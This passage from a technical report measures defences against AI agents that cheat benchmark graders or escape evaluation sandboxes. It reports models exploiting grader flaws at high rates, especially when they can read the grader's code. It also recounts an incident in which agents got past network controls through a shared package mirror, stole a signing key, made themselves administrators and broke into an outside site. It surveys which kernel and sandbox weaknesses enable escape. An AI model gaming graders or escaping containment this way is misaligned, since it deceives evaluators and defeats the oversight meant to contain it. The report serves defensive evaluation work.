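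These estimates assume that the defenders repair every flaw they find without adding new ones. If both sides put in the same effort, the agent can expect to find k flaws. If the defenders put in ten times the agent's effort, the number falls to about 0.14k, and if the agent puts in ten times theirs, it rises to about 3.5k. With k equal to 3, the defenders would need about 43 times the agent's effort to bring the expected number below 0.1. When agents share their discoveries, the agent's effort, A, is the whole group's effort.

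The formula gives a higher risk than Böhme and Falk do for a similar problem. They imagine a defender who uses 100 times as many machines as before, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. They put the chance that an attacker with twice as many machines as the defender finds another at 15% or less. But five bugs for a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling. If that rate continues, an attacker starting from scratch can expect to find 0.75 × log₂ 3, or about 1.2, more bugs and has about a 70% chance of finding at least one.

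Defenders have some advantages. They can read the grader's code, which the agent often can't, so they find flaws at a higher rate. They can also search for weeks before a test that lasts a few hours. Epoch AI cites a report by Palo Alto Networks that models such as Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI adds that Mythos Preview gives fewer false reports and judges severity better, which saves engineers' time.

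The formula also assumes that both sides can find the same kinds of flaw. If the defenders search with last year's model, extra effort won't reveal flaws that only the new model being tested can find. The company that built the new model can use it for the audit, but an outside evaluator may not get access until the test begins. The audit also needs its own sandbox, which the model may escape.

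## Which grader hardening practices have measured effects

The best-tested way to harden a grader is to move it out of the agent's environment, then have an AI model repeatedly attack and repair it. On one set of Terminal-Bench tasks, this cut the share that Claude Opus 5 could cheat on from 87.3% to 17.6%. But Opus 5 still cheated on 71.6% of the tasks when it could read the grader's code. Simpler defences also help, but some repairs stop cheating mainly by rejecting honest work too.

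### Separate grading and repeated repair

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can harden a grader against stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models then attacked them.

The procedure first separates the grader from the agent. A program runs the reference solution in a temporary container and records which files the solution changes. From then on, the grader runs in a fresh container and receives only the files on a list based on those changes. The first list is broad and usually includes the agent's whole working directory.

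Luna then attacks the task. It can read the grader's code and has up to three attempts per round. If an attack succeeds, Luna also proposes a repair, which may change the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files. The repair has to pass three checks:

- A reviewing model looks for changes that weaken the tests or alter what the task requires.
- Every honest solution already on file must still pass.
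- A solver that has not seen the grader must be able to complete the task.

The next round attacks the repaired version. This repeats for up to 15 rounds but normally stops early once Luna fails all three attempts.

In the final test, each stronger model had three attempts per task under each of three conditions: with the task description alone, with the description plus eight published exploits, and with the description plus the grader's code. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

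| Attacker | Extra information | Original | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 68.6% | 31.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Published exploits | 99.0% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grader's code | 98.0% | 96.1% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 87.3% | 47.1% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Published exploits | 100% | 27.5% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Grader's code | 100% | 99.0% | 71.6% |
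| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 37.3% | 28.4% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published exploits | 46.1% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grader's code | 95.1% | 87.3% | 58.8% |

Separation stopped most of the published exploits but hardly any attacks by models that could read the code. The row that applies to a real test depends on how much the agent knows about the grader. A private grader is closer to the rows where models couldn't read the code, but an agent may find a public benchmark's grader online or remember it from training.

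After separation, all three models did worse with the published exploits than without them, probably because they wasted attempts on exploits that no longer worked. An evaluator who tested a repaired grader only against published exploits would therefore overestimate its security.

Luna could already solve and exploit all 102 of these tasks. Results on other collections were mixed. On 155 tasks from SETA, a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks, Opus 5's success rate without the code fell from 99.4% to 50.3%, and its success rate with the code fell from 100% to 86.5%.

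KernelBench asks agents to write faster programs for graphics chips. After GPT-5.6 Terra repaired 53 of its tasks, Opus 5's success rate at exploiting them fell from 98.1% to zero without the grader's code, but only from 100% to 88.7% with it. A KernelBench grader has to run the agent's program to time it, so the two can't be fully separated.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. The model calls cost about $1.45 per task for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for KernelBench, not counting some of the reviewing and judging.

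### Diminishing returns

Zeng and colleagues also had Opus 5 attack intermediate versions of the Terminal-Bench graders. Converted from percentages, the numbers of exploitable tasks out of 102 were:

| Rounds of repair | Without the grader's code | With the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 102 |
| 0 (separation only) | 48 | 101 |
| 2 | 29 | 86 |
| 5 | 20 | 81 |
| 10 | 19 | 76 |
| 15 | 18 | 73 |

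Against an attacker without the code, the first two rounds protected 19 tasks and the last ten protected two. Against an attacker with the code, after the second round, each doubling of the number of rounds protected roughly four or five more tasks, which resembles the constant gain per doubling in fuzzing. If that pace continued, 30 rounds would still leave nearly 70 of the 102 tasks exploitable.

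With the code, Opus 5 found the remaining flaws easy to find and exploit. It succeeded in 63.1% of all its attempts on the final graders, and these successes all came from 73 tasks, on which it succeeded about 88% of the time. Over 15 rounds, Luna had either missed these flaws or failed to repair them. This pattern fits the access model better than the idea that Opus 5 merely searches faster.

### Ranking the parts of the procedure

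Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the procedure removed. The attack figures below show the share of tasks on which Opus 5 cheated, and the last column shows the share of its honest attempts that passed.

| Version | Attacks without code | Attacks with code | Honest attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 17.6% | 71.6% | 91.2% |
| Fixed list of files | 37.3% | 96.1% | 93.8% |
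| One repair instead of repeated rounds | 38.2% | 87.3% | 93.8% |
| Luna cannot read the grader | 45.1% | 96.1% | 93.8% |
| No separation | 53.9% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| No checks on repairs | 12.7% | 64.7% | 71.2% |

Separation made the most difference. Without it, the published exploits still worked on 94.1% of tasks after all the repairs, compared with 6.9% under the full procedure.

Letting Luna read the grader came next. With separation alone, Opus 5 could cheat on 47.1% of tasks. Adding Luna without letting it read the grader lowered this only to 45.1%, a difference of two tasks. Nearly all the benefit of the repairs therefore depended on access to the grader's code, which any team can give its own auditor for free.

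Repeated repair and revising the list of files were about equally important against an attacker without access to the code. The single repair could draw on up to 15 successful attacks, but they all targeted the same unrepaired grader. In one bug-repair task, the single repair left the grader relying on a component that the agent could alter, and Opus 5 cheated in all three attempts with access to the code. Attacks during repeated repair had exposed that weakness, and Opus 5 failed three times to cheat the resulting grader. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the single repair cost about a sixth as much.

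Sharing repairs between tasks can also help if the tasks use the same grader. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the procedure in which 100 KernelBench tasks shared a store of repairs. The final grader for the one task evaluated contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none of its own. When the attacking model couldn't read the grader, published exploits succeeded in 52% of attempts without the shared store and 6% with it.

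### Honest solutions lost to careless repairs

The version with no checks on repairs had the lowest attack rates in the table, 12.7% and 64.7%, but it also rejected a lot of honest work. Opus 5 could honestly solve about 75 of the 102 tasks within three attempts, compared with 100 under the full procedure. A grader that rejects everything would have an attack rate of zero, so an attack rate means little unless the honest pass rate is published with it.

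Of the three checks, replaying known solutions had the clearest effect on honest work: removing it lowered the pass rate of honest attempts from 91.2% to 87.6%. Removing the fresh solver made no overall difference, though in one case the solver caught a repair that had passed all 11 replays and would have blocked a new honest solution. Without the reviewer, honest attempts did slightly better, but Opus 5 cheated on 26.5% of tasks without the code. Some of these differences are only a few tasks and could be chance.

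Zhong and colleagues ran into the same problem by accident. Their repairs to the KernelBench grader had to accept only one reference solution, which did not load custom code in the standard way that the task instructions recommend. The repairs blocked that method, and the final grader rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. After a model relaxed two of the defences, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's passed, and the recorded attacks still failed.

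Repairs can also reopen old flaws. In the relaxed versions of the KernelBench grader, Gemini's attacks without hints succeeded 2% of the time after two rounds, 61% after five and 0% after eight. Evaluators should therefore rerun old attacks as well as old solutions after each repair.

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the earlier version cut the success rate of attacks made without hints from 39% to 17%, but honest passes fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. That version used a fresh solver but did not replay known solutions. The later procedure reduced honest passes on Terminal-Bench by at most about two percentage points, although it also used newer models. On SETA, Gemini's honest passes still fell by eight points, so the checks don't protect every honest approach.

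### Patches and design flaws

Wang and colleagues tested how well patches work without a redesign, using the ten benchmarks they had exploited with BenchJack. They gave a coding agent the working exploits and the list of flaws for each benchmark and asked it to patch the benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

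The researchers continued with the four benchmarks that had improved: AgentBench, OSWorld, WebArena and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds in total, the exploitable share was below 10% on all four and zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' design. Those that stayed patched had stronger isolation, deterministic scoring, and strict formats for the agent's output. Where the agent and grader share a process or container, the agent may be able to alter any check that a patch adds.

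This explanation is open to some doubt. The researchers selected the four benchmarks because the first patch had worked on them, and SWE-bench Pro is a questionable example of good isolation because its tests run in the container the agent has altered. The Terminal-Bench results are better evidence, because fifteen rounds of repair without separation barely affected the published exploits, while separation alone stopped most of them.

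BenchJack can read all of a benchmark's code, so its failure to exploit OSWorld and WebArena is more reassuring than the same failure by an attacker that can't see the code. But Claude Code both attacked and patched the benchmarks, and may have missed the same flaws in both roles. The exploitable shares also don't measure whether the patched graders still accept honest work.

Some problems can't be fixed by changing the grader. Zhong and colleagues mention a Terminal-Bench task that asks for secure erasure of a file. The grader runs inside the container and can't access the underlying disk, so it can't distinguish secure erasure from ordinary deletion. The builders have to change the test environment or drop the task.

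Wang and colleagues also offer a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark builders. They did not measure how many flaws it prevents, but some items take very little effort. One is to run an agent that submits nothing and investigate any task where it scores above zero. This check would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks.

### Restricted access, locked graders and hidden tests

Other studies measured how often agents cheated without being told to. These rates depend on how inclined the agents were to cheat as well as on the flaws, so they aren't comparable with the rates from Zeng and colleagues, who instructed their models to attack.

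Thaman tested four defences, separately and together, with the 13 models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark.

| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Varying file names or markers in intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verifying each step of the work | 4.4% |
| Removing files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Protecting the grader and checking formats strictly | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

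Task success was almost unchanged, at 82.8% with all four defences and 83.2% with none. If each defence had blocked its share of exploits independently, the exploit rate with all four would have been about 1.3%. The measured rate was lower, which suggests that the defences mostly block different routes.

In a smaller experiment, *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested scripted attacks on machine-learning tasks that either altered the grader or read the hidden test data. Protecting the grader stopped the tampering, but every attempt to read the data still succeeded. Blocking access to the data stopped the reading but not the tampering. With both defences in place, the attacks failed in all 240 scripted runs, though this is evidence only about those two kinds of attack.

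The same defences increased median running time by 25% to 31% when the agents chose their own changes. Those agents were small models. They tried to alter the grader in half their runs and never tried to read the test data, so protecting the grader alone would have been enough for them.

Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating to nearly zero in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), but also lowered scores on normal tasks. The benchmark measures cheating with coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any pass means the agent cheated. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored most of the lost performance on normal tasks. This stopped agents from rewriting the tests, but some still wrote code that fitted the visible tests without solving the general problem.

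A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) withheld 30% of the tests for each programming problem, up to ten. On 145 clearly specified problems, three coding agents produced nine solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Five of these were improper shortcuts and four were honest attempts. Three other improper solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones.

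Hidden tests are more useful as part of a grader than for detecting cheats. The four honest solutions they failed had missed an edge case or run too slowly, so failing them was probably correct. For detecting cheats, Gabor and colleagues reasonably conclude that hidden tests add little to a language-model judge, which made only one mistake on the same kind of problem.

Instructions can also reduce cheating, but they leave the scoring flaws in place. Ghosh (2026) found in *Truthgate* that adding one sentence to the prompt reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheating on impossible tasks from 22 of 60 to between 1 and 8, depending on the wording.

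### What three failed attacks prove

When Luna failed three attacks in a row on a repaired task, the procedure usually labelled the task "robust" and stopped. Three failures are weak evidence even about Luna, since the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate per attempt is still 63%.

On one KernelBench task, Terra found and repaired five weaknesses in succession, and each repair passed all the checks. Its next three attacks failed, so the task was labeled "robust". But Opus 5 later found another way to make its own program look much faster than it was. Zeng and colleagues describe the label as the result of a limited search, not a security guarantee.

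More attempts would not have helped attackers who lacked the right information. On the repaired KernelBench tasks, Opus 5 failed in all 159 attacks without the grader's code. By the rule of three, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 2%. With the code, it cheated on 47 of the same 53 tasks. The 2% limit was reasonable for an agent that couldn't see the grader, but useless for estimating how many tasks had flaws.

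The three collections together give a minimum error rate for inferring that no exploit exists because none was found. After repair, Opus 5 found no exploit without the code on 214 of the 310 tasks. With the code, it cheated on 254. At most 96 of those 254 were tasks it had already exploited without the code, so at least 158 of the 214 tasks that survived three attacks without the code (about 74%) still had a scoring flaw that the same model could exploit.

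## Which sandbox hardening practices have measured effects

A team can harden a sandbox by writing code with fewer flaws, by cutting the agent off from existing flaws, or by making those flaws harder to exploit. Researchers have measured the effects of all three, but hardly any of the measurements come from AI agents attacking a sandbox. In the best measurements, ordinary exploit defences stopped most of the exploits built by AI models, and Rust code had about a thousand times fewer memory flaws than C or C++ code. Researchers know much less about how well several defences work together, and older research suggests that people usually overestimate the combined protection.

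### Memory-safe languages

Many serious flaws in operating systems are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. C and C++ allow this, but Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do it, and runtime checks cover much of the rest.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares memory-safety vulnerability rates in Android's Rust code and its C and C++ code. Google had found one potential vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, and fixed it before release. Google's historical figure for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million lines.

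The difference is too large to be chance, even though the Rust figure is based on a single flaw. Finding one flaw in 5 million lines is consistent with a true density of up to about 1.1 per million, which is still 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. People have had longer to search the older code, which might explain some of the difference, but the Rust code would have to contain about 5,000 undiscovered flaws to match the C and C++ density.

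Rust prevents only some kinds of flaw. Android's yearly count of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), and in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities. The rest include mistakes programmers can make in any language. Artifactory, the package mirror that OpenAI's agents broke into, is written mainly in Java, which is also memory-safe. Of its 43 vulnerabilities from the summer of 2026, 14 were caused by missing permission checks.

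Sandbox software may also be harder to write safely than most of Android. Firecracker, Amazon's program for running small virtual machines, has about 85,000 lines of Rust. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) lists a 2026 vulnerability in Firecracker that lets a virtual machine write to memory outside its allotted area. One such flaw in 85,000 lines is about 12 per million lines, or 60 times the Android figure. Cloud Hypervisor, a similar Rust program, had a memory flaw in the same year. Both programs share memory directly with the virtual machines they run, and Rust's compiler can't check all of the code that does so.

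### Standard exploit defences

Operating systems and compilers include defences that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, such as putting a program's data at unpredictable addresses. ExploitGym switched these defences back on and found that 6% of GPT-5.4's exploits still worked, compared with 18% of GPT-5.5's and 29% of Claude Mythos Preview's. The defences worked less well against the stronger models, so a figure measured last year will probably overstate how well they work now.

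A defence of this kind also worked in the Android case. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible pages. Vander Stoep reports that these pages made the Rust flaw impossible to exploit, because the program would crash before overwriting anything useful to an attacker.

### Removing kernel code and filtering system calls

Containers on the same machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent can trigger a kernel flaw only by getting the kernel to run the faulty code, usually through a system call (a program's request to the kernel). Evaluators can therefore reduce the number of reachable flaws by leaving unused features out of the kernel or blocking system calls the task doesn't need.

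*Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that automatically removes kernel features. The tool records which kernel functions a machine uses during normal work, identifies which of more than 11,000 configuration options those functions need, and builds a kernel with little else. The researchers tested it on a web server and on a workstation that shared files, and compared each resulting kernel with Ubuntu's standard one. They then traced which functions a sandboxed attacker could reach through system calls without passing a check for special privileges.

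| Reachable by a sandboxed attacker | Web server, standard | Web server, reduced | Workstation, standard | Workstation, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2.40 million | 0.43 million | 2.47 million | 0.55 million |
| Functions with a published vulnerability | 485 | 203 | 524 | 276 |

The amount of reachable code fell by about 80%, but the number of reachable functions with a known vulnerability fell by only about half. On the web server, the remaining code had more than twice as many of these functions per line as the standard kernel. Kurmus and colleagues suspect this is because people examine heavily used code more closely and report more of its flaws. If so, the true reduction in flaws is closer to 80%, but 50% is the more cautious figure for an evaluator to use.

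The web server used no new features after about ten minutes of recording. Agents are a harder case because an agent that can install any package may need features that no earlier run used.

Filtering system calls doesn't require a new kernel. In 2020, Seyedhamed Ghavamnia and colleagues worked out which system calls 150 public container images needed. They could block at least 145 of 326 calls for more than half of the containers, and the filters made 51 published kernel vulnerabilities unreachable. Like Kurmus and colleagues, they measured reachable flaws rather than attacks.

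A single kernel feature can account for a large share of exploits. Google (2023) reported that 60% of the kernel exploits submitted to it for payment in one year used io_uring, a feature that speeds up reading and writing. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences also used it. Google then restricted io_uring to trusted components.

Attackers can move to other features, so removing one behind 60% of exploits doesn't necessarily prevent 60% of future attacks. Google's later rules describe a test kernel with io_uring disabled. In the next kernel version, nftables, which filters network traffic, is disabled too, presumably because it had also become a popular target.

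### gVisor and small virtual machines

gVisor, which answers most system calls itself, and small virtual machines such as Firecracker's keep the agent away from the host's kernel almost entirely. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to break out.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products for running AI-generated code, each with its default settings. They tested whether code inside the sandbox could use 14 kernel features that appear in past exploits, and counted published vulnerabilities in the underlying software from May 2024 to May 2026.

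| Product | Underlying software | System calls its filter allows | Risky features available, of 14 | Published vulnerabilities | Possible escapes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor | 84 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| E2B | Firecracker | 55 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| microsandbox | libkrun (small virtual machines) | No filter | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Daytona | runc (containers) | No filter | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Not counted | 12 | 2 | 1 |

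Counting available features is a misleading way to rank these products. In Daytona, all 11 belong to the host's kernel, so one working exploit could give an agent control of the whole machine. In microsandbox, the available features belong to the virtual machine's own kernel, so an exploit would normally give the agent control of only that virtual machine.

Daytona is also unrepresentative of containers in general because it runs its containers in "privileged" mode, which turns off Docker's usual system-call filter. That filter allows 361 system calls, far more than gVisor's or Firecracker's. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also found that Daytona's containers could read the host's exact kernel version, which an agent could use to choose which published vulnerabilities to try.

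gVisor compares well on vulnerability counts, with only one published escape, from 2018. Firecracker's two possible escapes both appeared in 2026, and before then Andronchik and Lokhmakov had assumed that nobody had published one. They leave libkrun out of their ranking because its count of zero probably means few people have looked for vulnerabilities.

There is good evidence that gVisor and small virtual machines reduce what an agent can reach, but none of it comes from attacks. Nobody appears to have published a more useful experiment, which would give the same agents the same budget to attack an ordinary container, gVisor and Firecracker, and count the escapes from each.

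### Fuzzing, bounties and AI search

Developers can also find and fix remaining flaws before a test by fuzzing. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source programs continuously since 2016, and Google credits it with helping to fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025. Google's syzkaller tool fuzzes kernels by generating sequences of system calls. Among the five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared, gVisor had the best fuzzing, while libkrun's developers had not fuzzed it.

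Counts of repaired flaws don't show how many are left. The Linux kernel still had many after about ten years of fuzzing with syzkaller. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that agents running an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct kernel flaws in one scan and built an exploit for each that gave them full control of the machine. The kernel has about 40 million lines, which works out to about 0.024 flaws per thousand lines. That is more than twice the highest density of published vulnerabilities that Alhazmi and colleagues found in Windows, and it counts only flaws that the agents exploited.

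Each exploit cost about $1,280. Google's bounty programme for the kernel, kernelCTF, has offered at least $21,337 for an exploit of its latest long-term kernel. The comparison is rough, because kernelCTF pays only for the first exploit of each version and switches off some risky features. But evaluators probably shouldn't treat a high bounty as a sign that escapes are expensive.

Bounties can also test defences. kernelCTF runs one kernel on an old version with many known flaws and adds experimental protections. It pays researchers only if they clearly get past those protections. An evaluator could copy this by leaving known flaws in a spare sandbox and checking whether its other defences still stop an agent.

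The best measurement of how well defenders can find flaws using AI comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025. Seven automated systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four in five, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Any single system did worse than the seven together, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

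Finding flaws helps only if someone repairs them. Kernel maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed" as AI search pushed published vulnerabilities towards 2,000 per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Scanning the kernel again with the same model after the repairs would measure the benefit directly. If the second scan also found hundreds of exploitable flaws, the first would have done little to protect a sandbox.

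### Installing fixes sooner

The average number of known but unpatched flaws in a sandbox equals the rate at which relevant flaws become public multiplied by the delay in installing fixes. If four relevant flaws become public each year, an evaluator who takes 471 days to install each fix has an average of about five unpatched flaws at any time, compared with about 0.15 for one who takes two weeks.

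Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc projects normally released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but that products built on them could be far behind. Arrakis had not updated its copy of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, so it lacked all the 2026 fixes. E2B's default for customers who run their own servers had not changed in 399 days.

Waiting for a CVE record before updating can also be a mistake. gVisor's developers often fix a flaw in an ordinary release and publish the record months later. Installing every release protects users during those months, when attackers can work out the flaw from the changed code.

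The case for fast patching is based on this arithmetic and on single incidents, such as the one on 19 July, when OpenAI's agents exploited a published kernel flaw. The case would be stronger if someone had compared attacks on evaluators who patch quickly with attacks on those who don't.

### Ranking the evidence

This ranking reflects how good each comparison is, which isn't the same as how large the benefit is.

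| Rank | Practice | What it reduced | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard exploit defences | Successful attacks | Same models and flaws, with and without defences | Less effective against stronger models |
| 2 | Memory-safe languages | Flaws | Rust compared with C and C++ in Android | Covers one kind of flaw |
| 3 | Removing kernel code, filtering system calls | Reachable flaws | Past vulnerabilities put out of reach | No attacks tested |
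| 4 | gVisor and small virtual machines | Reachable kernel features | Five products tested on one machine | No attacks tested |
| 5 | AI search by defenders | Flaws, if repaired | Share of planted flaws found | No repeat search after repairs |
| 6 | Continuous fuzzing | Flaws | Thousands of repairs | No estimate of what remained |
| 7 | Bug bounties | Flaws | Showed which feature to restrict | Attackers can switch features |
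| 8 | Faster patching | Time that known flaws stay open | Arithmetic and single incidents | No comparison of attack rates |

Several common practices appear to have no published measurement of their effect on escapes by AI agents. They include short-lived credentials, lists of approved internet addresses, a fresh sandbox for every run, decoy files that set off an alarm, and periodic penetration tests. Some are still worth having. For example, OpenAI agents found secret keys left behind by earlier agents, and short-lived credentials would have been less useful to them.

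### Why layers fail together

Evaluators usually combine several of these practices, hoping that each layer will stop an agent that gets past the one before. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting past each of three layers, and the layers fail independently, its chance of getting past all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Independence is a strong assumption, and the best-known test of it in software did not support it.

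In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same missile-defence program without working together. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The average version failed on about 700 of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed.

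Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a general explanation a year earlier. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ, written E[θ]. Two independently written programs both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so the chance that they fail together on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

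The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if they were developed independently. For the same reason, capture-recapture estimates are too low when some flaws are easier to find than others.

For a sandbox, x can stand for a method of attack and θ(x) for the chance that it gets past a layer. Suppose 90% of methods have a 1% chance against each layer and the other 10% have a 41% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance that a random method gets past three layers is 0.69%, about 55 times the 0.0125% that comes from multiplying the averages. An agent that can tell which methods are strong has a chance of 0.41³, or nearly 7%.

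Unlike Knight and Leveson's programs, which all did the same job, the layers of a sandbox usually do different jobs, which should help. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs developed in different ways, replacing the variance with the covariance between the two kinds of program, which can be negative. Two layers can therefore fail together less often than independent layers would, if each is strong where the other is weak. A virtual machine and a network block are a better pair in this respect than two firewalls with the same rules.

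A shared service can undo this advantage. If the service has a chance s of giving an agent a way around all three layers, the chance of an escape is

s + (1 − s) × p₁p₂p₃

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of getting past each layer. With s at 1% and each p at 5%, the result is about 1.01%, or 80 times the figure without the shared service. Adding a fourth layer would make almost no difference. Securing or removing the shared service would make a large one.

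In OpenAI's incident, the shared service was Artifactory, which gave agents a way around network controls that otherwise worked. Artifactory also held the key for signing its login tokens, so agents that stole the key could make themselves administrators.

Layers can also depend on the same setting or storage. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked the five products for seven standard Linux protections. In Daytona, one setting makes containers privileged and blocks four of the seven, and users can't restore them without changing the product's code. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes how information can leak between containers, and even between virtual machines, that use the same stored files. An evaluator who counts layers should therefore also list every service, credential, setting and disk that more than one layer depends on.

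### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI first restricted its infrastructure, which it said would slow its research. It then paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. In mid-August, many of its cybersecurity workloads were still paused until they could meet a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Pausing a test prevents escapes only until the test restarts.

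Its longer-term plan, published on 26 August, covers the sandboxes, the models and the staff who respond to alerts.

| Change | What it should reduce | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for all high-risk or untrusted code | Escapes from the sandbox | None |
| Separate network controls around the sandbox and the cluster of machines it runs on | Complete paths to the internet | None |
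| Isolating, restricting or replacing services such as Artifactory | Reachable flaws and shared failures | None |
| Regular attacks on the system by OpenAI's own models | Residual flaws | None |
| More sensors, decoys and alerts | Time before staff notice an attack | None |
| Automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Time before staff notice an attack | Replay of the July incident |
| Training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible | Attempts to escape | None |
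| Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test | Time before staff stop an attack | None |

Much of OpenAI's plan aims to reduce dependence between layers, so that breaching a single sandbox, network control or supporting service is not enough for an escape. OpenAI also intends to stop workloads from changing their own network limits. When it published the plan, it had built some of the new network controls but was still introducing the stronger sandboxes.

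OpenAI's monitoring has the most impressive result. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions and alerts staff if it finds signs of an attack. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the run.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the same incident. OpenAI has not published the monitor's false alarm rate or how well it detects other kinds of attack. "More than a day" also does not establish whether the alert would have come before the agents reached the internet, three days before the break-in. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

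OpenAI also measured the effects of two protections its customers already had. Its commercial software and prompts cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, as described earlier. Its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI replayed. Both protections make an agent less likely to succeed in an attack, but they don't remove any flaws from the sandbox. They may also be unsuitable for testing a model's full hacking ability, since they could stop the model from using it.

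Only the sandbox and network changes directly affect the number of containment flaws, and they have no published results. OpenAI could measure their effect by telling agents as capable as July's to escape the new system, then publishing the number of attempts and successes. A few failed attempts would not be enough, because the rebuilt Artifactory also withstood a few before agents got past it.

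## A worked estimate for one harness

An evaluator can combine the figures from the earlier sections into an estimate for a single harness. In this section's invented example, a thousand strong agents have about a 28% chance of finding a way out of the sandbox, but other plausible inputs give anything from 0.5% to near certainty. The estimate depends most on the chance that a given agent finds a given flaw, which hardly anyone has measured.

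The harness has 100 command-line tasks, each with a scripted grader that runs in the agent's own container. All the containers share one Linux kernel. Agents install software from a package mirror, using shared credentials, and a logging service records what they do. In this example, a "way out" is a single flaw that gives an agent a complete path to a system outside its sandbox. Every input to the estimate has a low, a middle and a high value.

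### Scoring flaws

The starting values come from the benchmark audits. For the share of tasks with flaws of their own, the low value is the share in the least affected collection, and the high value is the share Zeng and colleagues found in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The high value of three flaws per task comes from one task on which agents cheated in three ways.

| Input or result | Low | Middle | High |
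|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw affecting nearly every task | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of tasks with flaws of their own | 13% | 20% | 53% |
| Flaws in each such task | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Expected scoring flaws | 14 | 32 | 162 |
| Expected tasks an agent could cheat on | 57 | 84 | 98 |

If shared flaws occur independently, an 80% chance of at least one implies an average of −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.6 shared flaws. Adding the 30 flaws in individual tasks gives a total of about 32.

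### Code sizes

Linux kernel 7.2 has about 43.2 million lines (sk, *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). An agent in a container can reach only a small part of this. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) ran four simple workloads in containers and recorded which kernel lines they executed. In total, the workloads executed 90,595 of the 806,318 lines that the coverage tool counted. The tool's count is far below 43.2 million, presumably because it left out comments and code not included in that kernel build.

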